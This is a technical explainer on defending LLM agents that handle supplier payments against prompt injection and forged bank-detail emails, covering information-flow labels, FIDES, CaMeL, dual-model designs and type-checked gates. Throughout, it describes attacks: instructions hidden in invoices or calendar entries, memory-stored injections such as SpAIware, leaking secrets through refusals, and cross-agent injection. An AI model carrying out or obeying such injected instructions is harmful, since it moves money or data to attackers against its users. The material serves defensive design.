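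Some evidence weighs against letting a model choose the verdict itself. In *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose between adding, revising, ignoring, rejecting and deferring. It did better than five alternatives, but 25% of the records it wrote to the accepted store were wrongly accepted, compared with 28–34% for the others. All six used an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the test included many deliberately doubtful claims, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

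Xiao and colleagues also keep accepted, pending and rejected claims in separate lists, unlike GAMMA, which discards what it rejects. Deferring or rejecting a claim leaves the accepted facts unchanged, but a deferred claim is still awaiting an answer. Keeping rejected claims helps against fraud. If Harlow Paper denies any knowledge of the number 59103344, the gate can recognise it when it appears in another supplier's email.

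### When the evidence never arrives

If the evidence GAMMA needs never appears, the arm repeats its last subgoal until the attempt times out and fails. In a simulation, the only consequence is one failed attempt. But Harlow Paper's £18,400 is due on 30 June even if nobody answers the telephone.

The company has to choose how to handle payments while the change is pending. It could keep paying the old account, as GAMMA continues with the old subgoal. That is right if the email is forged, but if the supplier really has changed accounts, the payment may bounce or sit in an account it no longer uses. The payment tool described earlier instead skips any supplier with a pending change. This keeps money out of the wrong account, but it lets anyone who can send a plausible email delay a supplier's payments, and a new email each week could delay them indefinitely.

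Waiting can also become a system's only response. Lee and colleagues rebuilt an earlier agent, NeSyC, for their factory tests. Its planner usually found no plan, so the agent fell back on waiting. Over 3,000 turns it only waited, so it made no wrong repairs but fixed none of the 64 faults.

A rule can sometimes require evidence that cannot exist. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gates on teams of six agents with a common memory. A gate could accept a claim, request more evidence, leave the claim with the agent that made it, or abstain. A rule that required two independent sources let in 12–31% of false claims, depending on the model, but only 5–13% of true ones. A true claim with a single source can never meet such a rule, however long it waits. Harlow Paper's account number is such a claim, because only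 Harlow Paper is likely to tell the company about it. The acceptance rule therefore requires confirmation from the same supplier through a different channel, rather than a second source.

A waiting list can also have a size limit. *CoEM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads long documents in pieces and keeps passages whose importance is not yet clear. Keeping them was useful because in 32–45% of the questions sampled, the relevance of some evidence became apparent only later. When the list is full, the system turns the oldest passages into stored facts or drops them, and it does the same with everything left before it answers. A small model scores whether the passage supports each fact. In a payment system, dropping the oldest entries would let an attacker push a genuine change off the list by sending enough false ones. The main constraint there is the time employees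 have for telephone calls, since a few hundred suppliers' pending changes take up hardly any storage.

False alarms can easily waste that time. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, examined a system that checks whether agents have finished their tasks. It included an experimental checker that could advise but not block. Of the 518 cases this checker would have blocked, only 2 should have been blocked. If a person had reviewed each one, 516 of the reviews would have been unnecessary, and people who see that many false alarms may well stop reading them carefully.

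Nguyen and Tran's system gives every blocked claim an owner and a next action. For Harlow Paper, the entry could name an employee who must call by 10 June and a manager who takes over on 20 June if nobody has answered. Further emails about the same supplier's account should be added to the existing entry without resetting its dates. If the supplier still hasn't answered when the invoice falls due, the manager decides whether to pay the old account or pay late. Either way, the new account number stays out of the register, because a missed deadline is not evidence that the number is right.

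## Tracking where every value came from

A rule such as "only the supplier may change its account number" works only if the gate has a record of where each number came from. Asking the model for the source is unsafe, because an attacker can write an email that makes the model name a more trusted one. In taint tracking, ordinary software keeps the record. It labels each value on arrival with how far the company trusts the source or who may read the value, and copies that label to everything made from the value. When rules also allow or refuse actions based on the labels, the method is called information-flow control.

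### Combining labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called FIDES that works this way. Its simplest labels mark each value as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret.

The labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a join. The join, written ⊔, is the lowest label that is at or above both. Trusted sits below untrusted, and public below secret. That may look upside down, but the order shows which way data may move without special permission. A trusted value may go anywhere that accepts untrusted ones, but the reverse is forbidden. The join therefore picks the more restrictive label:

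```
trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
public  ⊔ secret    = secret
```

For labels with two parts, software joins each part separately. The supplier agent might combine these values:

| First value | Second value | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms (trusted, secret) | Company's published holiday calendar (trusted, public) | trusted, secret |
| Contract terms (trusted, secret) | Price list from a supplier's website (untrusted, public) | untrusted, secret |
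| Harlow Paper's invoice (untrusted, secret) | Price list from a supplier's website (untrusted, public) | untrusted, secret |

In the second row, each starting label is stricter than the other in one part, so neither is above the other, and their join is stricter than both. Because a join never lowers a label, further calculation cannot make an untrusted value trusted. That takes endorsement, an explicit and recorded decision to treat the value as trusted.

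A label with only two levels of trust can't distinguish Harlow Paper from a debt collector who writes about Harlow Paper. A label can instead list everyone who could have written a value, and the join is the union of the lists. If the agent draws on emails from both senders, the result lists both, and a rule can block any account number for Harlow Paper whose list includes another outsider. For secrecy, the label lists permitted readers, and the join is the intersection. If the agent summarizes one document open to purchasing and accounts and another open to accounts and legal, only accounts can read the summary.

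The accuracy of the labels depends on the evidence available when a value arrives. Company mail servers often already mark outside email as external, and they can check that a message came from the sender's domain. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a system that records the source of every value in a tool call, treats any source it cannot identify as hostile. None of these measures exposes the forged number 59103344, because it came from Harlow Paper's own mailbox and its label therefore lists Harlow Paper as the writer.

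### The step that blocks a payment

Costa and colleagues add labels to each step of the agent's loop, in which the model writes a tool call and the software adds the result to the context. The user's request starts as trusted, each tool result has its own label, and the context's label is the join of the labels of everything in it. Whatever the model writes inherits the label of the context it read.

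Before running a tool call, the software checks it against a policy. For consequential actions, the policy requires the call and all its arguments to be trusted. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay Harlow Paper's new invoice:

| Step | What happens | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request arrives | trusted |
| 2 | The model writes a call to fetch the email, and the software allows it | trusted |
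| 3 | The email arrives with an untrusted label | untrusted |
| 4 | The model writes a call to pay £18,400 to 40718265, which inherits the untrusted label | untrusted |
| 5 | The software checks the payment call, finds it untrusted and refuses to run it | untrusted |

The software blocks the payment at step 5, before any money moves. It does not need to recognise an attack, and it would block the payment even if the email were legitimate.

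The supplier agent usually pays weeks later, in a new task with an empty context. The labels still work if the software stores them alongside the data. When a tool writes to the register, the loop labels the new value with the join of the call's label, its arguments' labels and the labels of anything the tool may have read. A number copied from the email on 3 June therefore goes into the register as untrusted. On 30 June the lookup returns it with that label, and the payment fails the same check. If the database has no column for labels, the lookup returns the number with nothing to mark it as untrusted.

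The loop relabels everything a tool might have written, so a general "update the register" tool could make every supplier's row untrusted after one email. A tool limited to one supplier's row avoids this.

A second policy protects secrets by letting the agent send information through a channel only if everyone on that channel may read it. For example, the agent could not quote a rival's prices in a reply to Harlow Paper. An injected instruction can still determine which action the agent takes, but the policy limits what that action can reveal.

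### Why one email marks the whole session

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow the code. If the code calculates the due date as the invoice date plus thirty days, the tracker can tell that the supplier's address didn't affect it. A model has no such code to follow, and *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that any token of the input (a word or part of one) may influence any token of the output. An email can supply the number in a payment, but it can also affect which supplier the model picks or which other document it overlooks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes tracking labels through models as an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to receive the labels of all the inputs.

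This quickly starts to block legitimate actions. Suppose the agent reads forty emails, and an employee then types in the details of the office rent and asks the agent to pay it. The emails have nothing to do with the rent, but reading them made the context untrusted, so the software refuses the payment. Security researchers call this label creep. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, many banking tasks required the agent to read a file first, and reading it blocked the transaction the user had asked for. In another task, the agent made its context untrusted by listing chat channels it didn't need.

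Starting a new task for each job would fix the rent payment, but it would not help with a job that needs both an email and a payment. FIDES goes further by storing untrusted results in variables that the planning model cannot see.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Data can affect an action in two ways, shown in these two lines:

```
pay("Harlow Paper", email.account_number)
if email.category == "final notice": pay("Harlow Paper", register.account_number)
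```

The first line has an explicit flow, because a value from the email becomes part of the payment. The second has an implicit flow, because the email determines whether the payment happens, even though nothing from the email appears in it. A tracker that only follows copied values would label the second payment trusted if the number in the register was trusted.

Catching implicit flows takes a label for the program's current position as well as for its data. *SPA* (2026) uses this rule for each step of an agent's plan:

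```
label of step = label of program position ⊔ labels of all values used
```

Inside the "final notice" branch, the program's current position carries the email's untrusted label, so the payment does too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small formal language for agents, also tracks this kind of influence. It warns that tracking that ignores control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and a language model can turn any sentence it reads into a decision.

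FIDES's guarantee covers only explicit flows. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which leaves out what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. They judged it too restrictive to cover those inferences as well, because doing so would in effect forbid any call that outsiders might observe once the agent had read a secret.

The loop also catches some implicit flows. If the model itself reads "final notice" and decides to pay, its payment call inherits the untrusted label and the policy blocks it. But if the email leads the model to skip a payment, the model makes no call for the policy to check.

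Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that an agent can leak secrets through what it declines to do. They asked an agent to clean up a page that mixed real private records with invented ones. The agent refused to delete the real records, which revealed that they were real. This attack leaked 34.7% of the private items from a live agent with an earlier defence. A new defence that checked every write and share outside the agent's context cut the leak to zero. The check can still make mistakes because it uses a separate model to compare the proposed output with the protected records.

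### Rerunning the model without the untrusted inputs

One remedy for label creep is to find out whether the model needed the untrusted material at all. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, first let the model answer from all the documents. They then measure how well the model predicts that same answer from the trusted documents alone. Their measure of quality, U, is the negative of perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts a text. They drop the untrusted documents if

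```
U(answer | all documents) − U(answer | trusted documents) ≤ λ
```

where λ is a tolerance the designer picks. Finally, they run the model again on the trusted documents only, discard the first answer and return the second one with a trusted label.

The last step keeps the label accurate even if the search wrongly drops a document that mattered. The new answer may be worse, but none of the dropped document's text went into it. An attacker's email can still affect whether the search drops it, so a small implicit flow remains.

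In an artificial test with 14 documents per question, the search found exactly the right sets of sources 86% of the time. Asking the model which documents it had used worked 2% of the time with a small Llama 2 model and 13% with a large one. On news articles, with the small model, the search relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where that was possible. In 23% of the cases where it did so, it had dropped a source that the answer needed. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

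This method would let the rent payment through, since the model can write the same call without the emails. It wouldn't help with Harlow Paper's change of bank, because the new number appears only in the email. Without that email, the model would give the old number or none.

### Estimating influence inside the model

A less demanding approach is to estimate how much each input affected the output and drop the labels of inputs that had little effect. Štorek and colleagues estimate the effect of a piece of text by slightly changing the numbers that represent it and measuring how much the model's predictions change. In their example, a job applicant has planted an instruction in a CV. They estimate that the planted text contributed 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's criteria.

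They also prove that their measure does not understate the influence of a piece of text, but the proof holds only for small changes around the text the model read. It does not cover swapping one account number for another, which is a large change. The measure works especially poorly when a model is nearly certain of its output, as it is when copying eight clear digits from an email, because the signal shrinks towards zero as the probability of the chosen token approaches 1.

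*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by measuring attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. The paper proves that small changes to an input can affect the output only through attention, but also that an input the model barely attends to can still decide the output. Low attention therefore doesn't show that an input is harmless, so *Sightline* trains a classifier on labelled examples and sets its threshold to miss about 1% of real influences.

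In tests on prompts from open-source programs, 12–14% of inputs had not affected the output, so the cautious rule was right about most inputs. *Sightline* removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, or roughly 5–9% of all labels. When Xu and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of an agent under attack, with a looser target of 5% missed influences, *Sightline* removed half the unnecessary labels. A policy using the remaining labels blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack, but with so few calls the true miss rate could still be about 8%.

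This approach gives up certainty about any single call. The 1% is an average over inputs that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker has good reason to write an email that doesn't resemble them. For payments, a designer could let the cautious labels decide which calls to block, and use these estimates only to decide which blocked calls a person should review first.

### Reconstructing the path afterwards

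*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that looks for influence in the log after an agent has finished. NeuroTaint records which outside sources came before each sensitive tool call, including sources the agent stored in an earlier session. It then searches the call for a unique marker that it added to the source text, then for shared strings of characters, and then for passages with similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral, a check aimed at implicit flows.

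In a test on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow, NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios. Most of the misses involved text that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory later. The false alarms mostly came from outputs on the same topic as the source, or from facts the model already knew.

Cai and colleagues report far more errors for FIDES, with 92 misses and 106 false alarms. But their version of FIDES looked for known paths between tools, whereas the loop described above marks every call the model writes after reading untrusted text. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well that loop works.

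NeuroTaint works after the fact, so by the time it reports that an email influenced a payment, the money has gone. Its account of what the agent would have done without the email is a model's guess, and the confidence score is another guess by the same model. NeuroTaint could still help an employee investigating a bad payment find which email to look at.

### Checking each argument separately

An email may properly influence some parts of a payment call but not others. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that keeps a separate record of what influenced each argument, and another of what influenced the decision to make the call. If untrusted text may have influenced a protected argument, its gate refuses the call unless trusted code has checked the value and released it for that argument alone. The gate also refuses the call if the argument's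 influences are unknown.

For the supplier agent, the rules might look like this:

| Part of the payment call | May an unchecked email influence it? |
|---|---|
| Account number | No |
| Amount | No; code must first match it to an order |
| Reference text on the payment | Yes, if no program acts on the text |
| Whether, when and how often to pay | No |

The last row would stop an email claiming that the first payment failed and asking for another. Checking only the arguments' sources would miss this attack, because the account number and amount could both be right. In a set of 20 constructed attacks, an approximation that checked only the arguments' sources stopped 12, and the full system stopped all 20.

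A model mixes everything it reads, so this design has it write each protected argument in a separate run that contains only the material allowed to influence that argument. When the model runs on a provider's servers, the company using it controls what goes into each run but can't inspect what happens inside. Santos-Grueiro claims only that the design stops actions whose recorded influences break the policy, not that it rules out every influence within the model.

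In 400 coding tasks, the gate let no unauthorised action through, and the agent safely completed 231 of the tasks. The other 169 (42%) failed. In 73 of these, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, the gate found no authorisation for the change, and in 35, it let the action through but the agent did the task wrongly.

Tracking also takes careful preparation. The 24 tools that Santos-Grueiro examined had 149 arguments, of which 85 needed protection. A first review of the rules found 18 mistakes, including rules that accepted an approval written in ordinary prose. If the company forgot to protect the account number, the gate would let an email set it.

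### What a trusted label does not cover

Suppose the company scans its own signed contract with Harlow Paper and labels the scan trusted. The contract gives the account number as 40718265, but the model reads 40778265. Every input was trusted, so the result is trusted too, and the payment passes the policy. The label correctly records that the number came from the contract, but nothing has checked the digits against the page. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted.

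A decision can go wrong in the same way. In one of their banking tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but the untrusted descriptions were hidden from it. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the description. The labels and policies did not prevent this, because the agent had based its guess entirely on trusted data.

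A designer could count the model as a possible writer. The company and the model would then both be listed as writers of the misread number, and a rule could require a check on any account number a model had handled. The rule would flag 40778265, but it would also flag correctly read numbers, and finding the wrong digit would still require rereading the contract or calling Harlow Paper.

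## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A system can avoid label creep, where a single untrusted email blocks unrelated payments, by having one model plan the work and another read the email. The planning model's context then stays trusted, and an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that can call tools.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a design with three parts. The privileged model takes requests from the user, plans the work and calls tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because Willison assumes that it could start obeying an attacker at any moment. The controller is an ordinary program that runs both models, carries out the tool calls and stores the results in variables. It gives the privileged model the names of the variables but never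 their contents.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to update Harlow Paper's bank details from its latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model writes a call to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches and stores the email, and reports only that `$VAR1` is ready.
4. The privileged model writes a query for the quarantined model: find the new account number in `$VAR1`.
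5. The controller swaps in the text of the email, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer, 40718265, as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model writes a call to set Harlow Paper's account number to `$VAR2`.
7. The controller fills in the digits and updates the register.

The privileged model completes the job without reading the email. If the invoice contained white text with an instruction to pay every open invoice to one account, only the quarantined model would read it, and that model can't make payments. AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents under attack, includes a bill containing an instruction to pay the attacker as well. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out that a fixed plan with a single payment command, and no way to repeat it, pays at most once.

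The controller must never pass the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, because that text could contain the attacker's instruction. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose its answer from a fixed list. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. The supplier agent's message categories would fit this exception.

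An employee can also defeat the separation by accidentally pasting Harlow Paper's email into the request. The privileged model then receives the email's text as if the employee had written it. Willison called the design "pretty bad", because it is harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through can undo all the protection.

### An unchanged plan with a false number

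If the email is forged and gives the number 59103344, the same seven steps put the attacker's number in the register. The attacker does not need to change the plan, which copies whatever number the quarantined model returns. A hidden instruction could also make that model return 59103344 when the visible invoice shows 40718265.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the March 2025 paper that introduced the CaMeL system. Willison (2025) quotes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can plant text in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the agent then sends the document there.

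What an attacker can change depends on which values the plan takes from untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, summarises a case where a user asks an agent to send the day's schedule to a named boss, so the plan reads the calendar and sends an email to the boss's address. A poisoned calendar entry can change the body of the email but not the recipient.

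Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, describes the gap mathematically. Each query in the plan stores an answer in a variable:

```
x := q(y1, ..., yk)
```

Here `y1` to `yk` are the values passed to the quarantined model, and `q` is the function that turns them into an answer. Without an attack, `q` answers the question properly. In an attack, the attacker chooses `q`, but the plan stays the same. The attacker therefore can't add a tool call, but can make `x` anything that `q` can compute from its inputs, including any secrets they contain.

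In one of Dongol's examples, a plan gives the quarantined model a user's private notes and an attacker's email, and asks it to write a reply. The email causes the model to copy the notes into the reply, which the plan then sends. Labelling the notes as private stops the leak, but it also stops an honest reply, because both replies are computed from the notes. When the supplier agent drafts a reply to Harlow Paper, it is better not to give the quarantined model a rival's prices.

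### CaMeL's plan, interpreter and permissions

CaMeL closes part of the gap by tracking where each value came from and checking that origin before the value reaches a tool. Its privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the checks. The interpreter attaches two records, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to every value. One lists the value's sources and the other lists who may read it. Each tool has a policy, a small Python function that examines the proposed call, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call.

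If the employee also wants the accounts team to know about the new number, the plan might be:

```
email = get_latest_email("Harlow Paper")             # check 1

number = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the new account number", email,
    output=EightDigits)                              # check 2

send_message("accounts", "New number: " + number)    # check 3

set_account("Harlow Paper", number)                  # check 4
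```

| Check | What the interpreter examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's name, which the employee gave | Allowed; `email` gets Harlow Paper's mailbox as its source, and company staff and Harlow Paper as its readers |
| 2 | The format of the answer | Accepted if it is eight digits; `number` inherits the email's source and readers |
| 3 | Who may read `number` | Allowed, because the accounts team may read the email |
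| 4 | Where `number` came from | Refused, because the company's policy accepts a new account number only from the record of a telephone call |

In the dual-model design, the fourth line would have changed the register. CaMeL blocks that change whether the number is 40718265 or 59103344, because its interpreter has a record of where the number came from but not of whose account it is. The agent can then hold the number until an employee has made the call.

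CaMeL refuses the fourth line only after it has sent the message to accounts. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that examines every path through the plan before any of it runs. One rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from a tainted source. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and rewrites the plan.

They also rank the quarantined model's output as less trusted than raw text from outside. A policy based on this ranking could block the misread 40778265 even if the model had read it from the company's own signed contract. It would also block correctly read numbers, so someone would still have to check them.

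Because reading is easier than planning, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest using a smaller quarantined model, perhaps running on the user's own machine. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive the emails. The drawback for the register is that a weaker model may misread more digits.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that frequent approval requests can tire users. CaMeL's ordinary tracking can also miss information that leaks through which branch a program takes, although Dongol notes that its strict mode is designed to catch this.

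### When one agent instructs another

The separation can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three GPT-5.2 agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. It got the records from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary into a sentence asking the third agent to send it to Julie.

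The third agent treated that whole sentence as its user's request. An instruction planted in the database was still in the summary, so a privileged model received it as trusted text and added a line to its plan that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The plans of the first two agents did not change.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions but can refer to the values only by name. The supplier agent would need the same arrangement if it handed invoices to a separate payments agent.

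Stored text can cause the same failure within one agent. Dongol models SpAIware, an attack in which a web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction to its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded that memory into later conversations, where the instruction made it leak the user's messages. *SPA* protects against this by giving later plans only a description of each stored result, such as its format and purpose. On 30 June, the privileged model could receive a description of the account number stored from Harlow Paper's email without receiving the email's text.

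### FIDES hides only what would lower trust

Willison's controller hides the result of every tool call, including trusted facts that could help the privileged model plan. FIDES, the agent built by Costa and colleagues, hides a value only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive:

```
if label(value) ⊑ label(context): show the value
otherwise: store it in a new variable and show the variable's name
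```

The symbol ⊑ means "at or below" in the order of labels, where trusted is below untrusted. FIDES applies the test to each field of a result separately. When Harlow Paper's email arrives in a trusted context, the privileged model might see the time the company's server recorded, but only a variable name in place of the body. If the context already has the body's label, showing the body would not change the context's label, so FIDES shows it.

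Suppose the employee asks the agent to follow the company's procedure for whatever kind of message Harlow Paper has sent. The privileged model can't choose a procedure while the message is hidden, so it takes these steps:

1. It asks the quarantined model which of the three categories fits the body, and specifies that the answer must be one of them. Software can enforce this by blocking any other output as the model writes. The answer goes into a new variable.
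2. It calls a tool that reveals this variable, and sees "change of details".
3. It has the quarantined model extract the account number into another variable, which stays hidden.
4. It writes a call to hold the hidden number as a proposed change.

The revealed category still came from an untrusted email, so FIDES also records the answer's type in the label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes or no lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. A policy can then allow an action after the privileged model has seen a category, but refuse it after the model has seen free text.

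A choice among three categories carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while an eight-digit number carries up to log₂ 10⁸, or about 26.6 bits. Eight digits are too few to hold a written instruction, but an attacker can use them to supply any eight-digit account number. A fixed format therefore keeps injected instructions from reaching the privileged model, but it doesn't keep false values out of the register.

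Short text is harder to judge. The paper on design patterns suggests letting a coding agent see method names from untrusted documentation if they are at most 30 characters long. Willison doubts that this is safe, because a name like `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()` might persuade an agent to delete files.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with its policies stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, but that result doesn't show that it would stop a false account number. The payment policy they tested checked only whether the privileged model had written the call in a trusted context, not the labels of the arguments. A privileged model that had never read the email could therefore write a payment call that passed this policy with 59103344 hidden in a variable. The stricter policy in the earlier payment example would block that call.

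Microsoft has since added an experimental version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), this version hides all untrusted results by default, which requires extra model calls. But it treats data from unlabeled tools as trusted. If a company forgot to label its email tool, the emails would go straight to the privileged model and the checks would treat them as trusted.

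### Which tasks can an agent plan in advance?

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. Let *D* be all the states the data could be in, and let *S(d)* be the set of sequences that complete the task when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if the sets have at least one sequence in common:

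```
⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,  taken over every d in D
```

"Send Harlow Paper's latest invoice to accounts" is data-independent because the agent always fetches the invoice and forwards it, so the contents can stay in a variable throughout. "Deal with Harlow Paper's latest email" is data-dependent because an invoice and a change of bank details need different tool calls. Costa and colleagues classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5% of its office tasks, such as handling email and calendars.

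Some data-dependent tasks can still have a plan written in advance, with a branch for each possibility. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that in CaMeL, untrusted data can affect which branch runs but can't add a new one. The company therefore has to make each branch safe to run at the wrong time. If an attacker gets an ordinary reminder classed as a change of details, the agent opens an unnecessary hold. If one branch made a payment, the attacker could trigger that payment.

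FIDES can make such a choice during a task. In one test, a user asked it to book a named Paris hotel for certain dates if its rating was above 4. The quarantined model read the reviews and answered yes, and the privileged model read that answer and made the booking. Because the user had supplied the hotel's name and the dates, a false review could have caused an unwanted booking, but not at a different hotel.

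The hardest tasks are the ones whose steps nobody can list beforehand. Suppose a payment to Harlow Paper fails and the employee asks the agent to find out why and fix it. Harlow Paper's reply might mention a closed account, a merger or a problem nobody expected. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that the agent can reveal the reply to the privileged model, but this taints the model's context. The agent can then work out what happened, but a policy that requires a trusted context will stop it from making another payment.

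*Kaer* (2026) describes a compromise for teams of agents. The planner starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a step fails. The agent that failed has to choose from a fixed set of failure reports instead of explaining the failure in its own words. In one example, a malicious coding agent that can write free text gets the planner to run a script that sends secret keys to an outsider. With *Kaer*, that agent can only report a failure, and the planner decides for itself where to find the missing data. An attacker can still cause failures and influence which report the planner receives, so each revised plan has to pass the policies again. SPA avoids even this limited feedback because it never revises a plan, so a failed step ends the task.

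| Task for the supplier agent | Can the steps be fixed in advance? | Suitable design | What a malicious email can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Harlow Paper's latest invoice to accounts | Yes, and no model has to read it | Hidden variables alone | What accounts receives |
| Summarise the invoice for accounts | Yes, but a model has to read it | Dual-model design | The summary |
| Propose a new account number from an email | Yes, but the number needs protection | CaMeL, or FIDES with a policy that checks arguments | The proposed number, which stays on hold |
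| Follow the procedure for the email's category | Only as a choice among known branches | CaMeL with branches, or FIDES with a fixed list of answers | Which procedure runs |
| Find out why a payment failed and fix it | No | FIDES to investigate, then an employee to act | The diagnosis the employee sees |

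## Building the rule into the programming language

CaMeL and FIDES enforce their rules in purpose-built software, which works only if its developers made no mistakes. A programming language can do part of this enforcement. Its compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, can check the code before it runs and reject any that would put an unconfirmed account number in the register.

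### Separate types for proposals and facts

A type is the category a language gives to a value, such as text or a whole number, and it determines which functions accept that value. The simplest version of the rule has one type for proposed account numbers and another for confirmed ones, and lets only the gate create the confirmed type. A sketch in the language Rust:

```rust
mod gate {
    pub struct ProposedAccount  { pub supplier: String, pub number: String }
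    pub struct ConfirmedAccount { supplier: String, number: String }

    pub fn confirm(p: ProposedAccount, call: &CallRecord) -> Option<ConfirmedAccount> {
        if call.supplier() == p.supplier && call.number_read_out() == p.number {
            Some(ConfirmedAccount { supplier: p.supplier, number: p.number })
        } else {
            None   // the number stays on hold
        }
    }

    pub fn set_account(a: ConfirmedAccount) { /* write to the register */ }
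}
```

The fields of `ProposedAccount` are public (`pub`), so any code can create one. The fields of `ConfirmedAccount` are private, so only code inside the `gate` module can create one. If code outside the module passes a proposal straight to `set_account`, compilation fails with a type mismatch. If it tries to build a `ConfirmedAccount`, compilation fails because the fields are private. Account numbers aren't available at compile time, so the compiler can't distinguish the true 40718265 from the forged 59103344.

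`CallRecord` needs the same protection. If any code can create one, any code can invent a telephone call.

The Rust library converge-core, which runs teams of agents, shows how this can go wrong. Version 1.0.0 came out in January 2026, according to the package listing *converge-core* (2026). Its validator, which Pernyer wrote in *validation.rs*, turned a proposal into a fact if the proposal stated a confidence of at least 0.5, named an origin, and passed a few simple checks on its text. But *Struct Fact*, the documentation for that version's fact type, lists public fields and a public constructor, so any code could create a fact without the validator. The library's test that a model cannot bypass validation contains only comments explaining why the types make a bypass impossible.

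A later fact type, documented in *Struct TypesFact*, has private fields, and each fact carries a record of its approval. In Reflective Labs' *converge-core 3.7.3*, the gate makes facts only from proposals that its `validate_proposal` function has passed. But that function checks only that the proposal isn't empty, then marks every other check the policy requires as passed without running any of them. According to a comment in the code, real validation would test actual conditions. If the company's policy required a check called "telephone call", every new fact would be recorded as having passed it, even if nobody had called.

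*Converge Core*, the library's documentation, argues that code can bypass runtime checks but not guarantees made by types. The types do guarantee that a proposal went through the gate, but not that the gate did anything useful.

They also apply only inside the running program. The register has to survive a restart, so software saves its records as text and later turns the text back into typed values. The later fact type supports this, so other code can also create a fact by writing text in the right format and loading it. In May 2026, Reflective Labs' *fact.rs* described a different safeguard for a related type. Any code may build a value that looks like an accepted fact, but only the library's engine can add it to the live store. The supplier agent's payment tool likewise takes account numbers only from the register. The company must also set the database's permissions so that only the gate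 can change the account-number column.

### Checking before the run and during it

Type checking is static: it happens before the program runs and covers every path through the code, including branches that no test reaches. The labels in CaMeL and FIDES are dynamic. They stay attached to values while the program runs, so they can depend on facts nobody knew beforehand, such as who sent the email on 3 June. But a dynamic check can fail halfway through a job, as in the earlier CaMeL example, where the message to accounts had already gone out.

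An agent complicates static checking, because the model writes part of the program after the company has built the rest. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, deal with this by checking each piece of code as soon as the model has written it. Their system, ELBA, uses the language Haskell for both the surrounding application and the model's code:

1. The application asks the model for a program and specifies the type its result must have.
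2. The model writes the program.
3. ELBA runs the type checker. If the program fails, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. If the program passes, ELBA runs it.

Haskell's types also describe effects, which are things a program does besides calculating, such as writing a file or sending a message. If the application requires a whole number, a program that deletes files and then returns a number has the wrong type, and ELBA rejects it at step 3.

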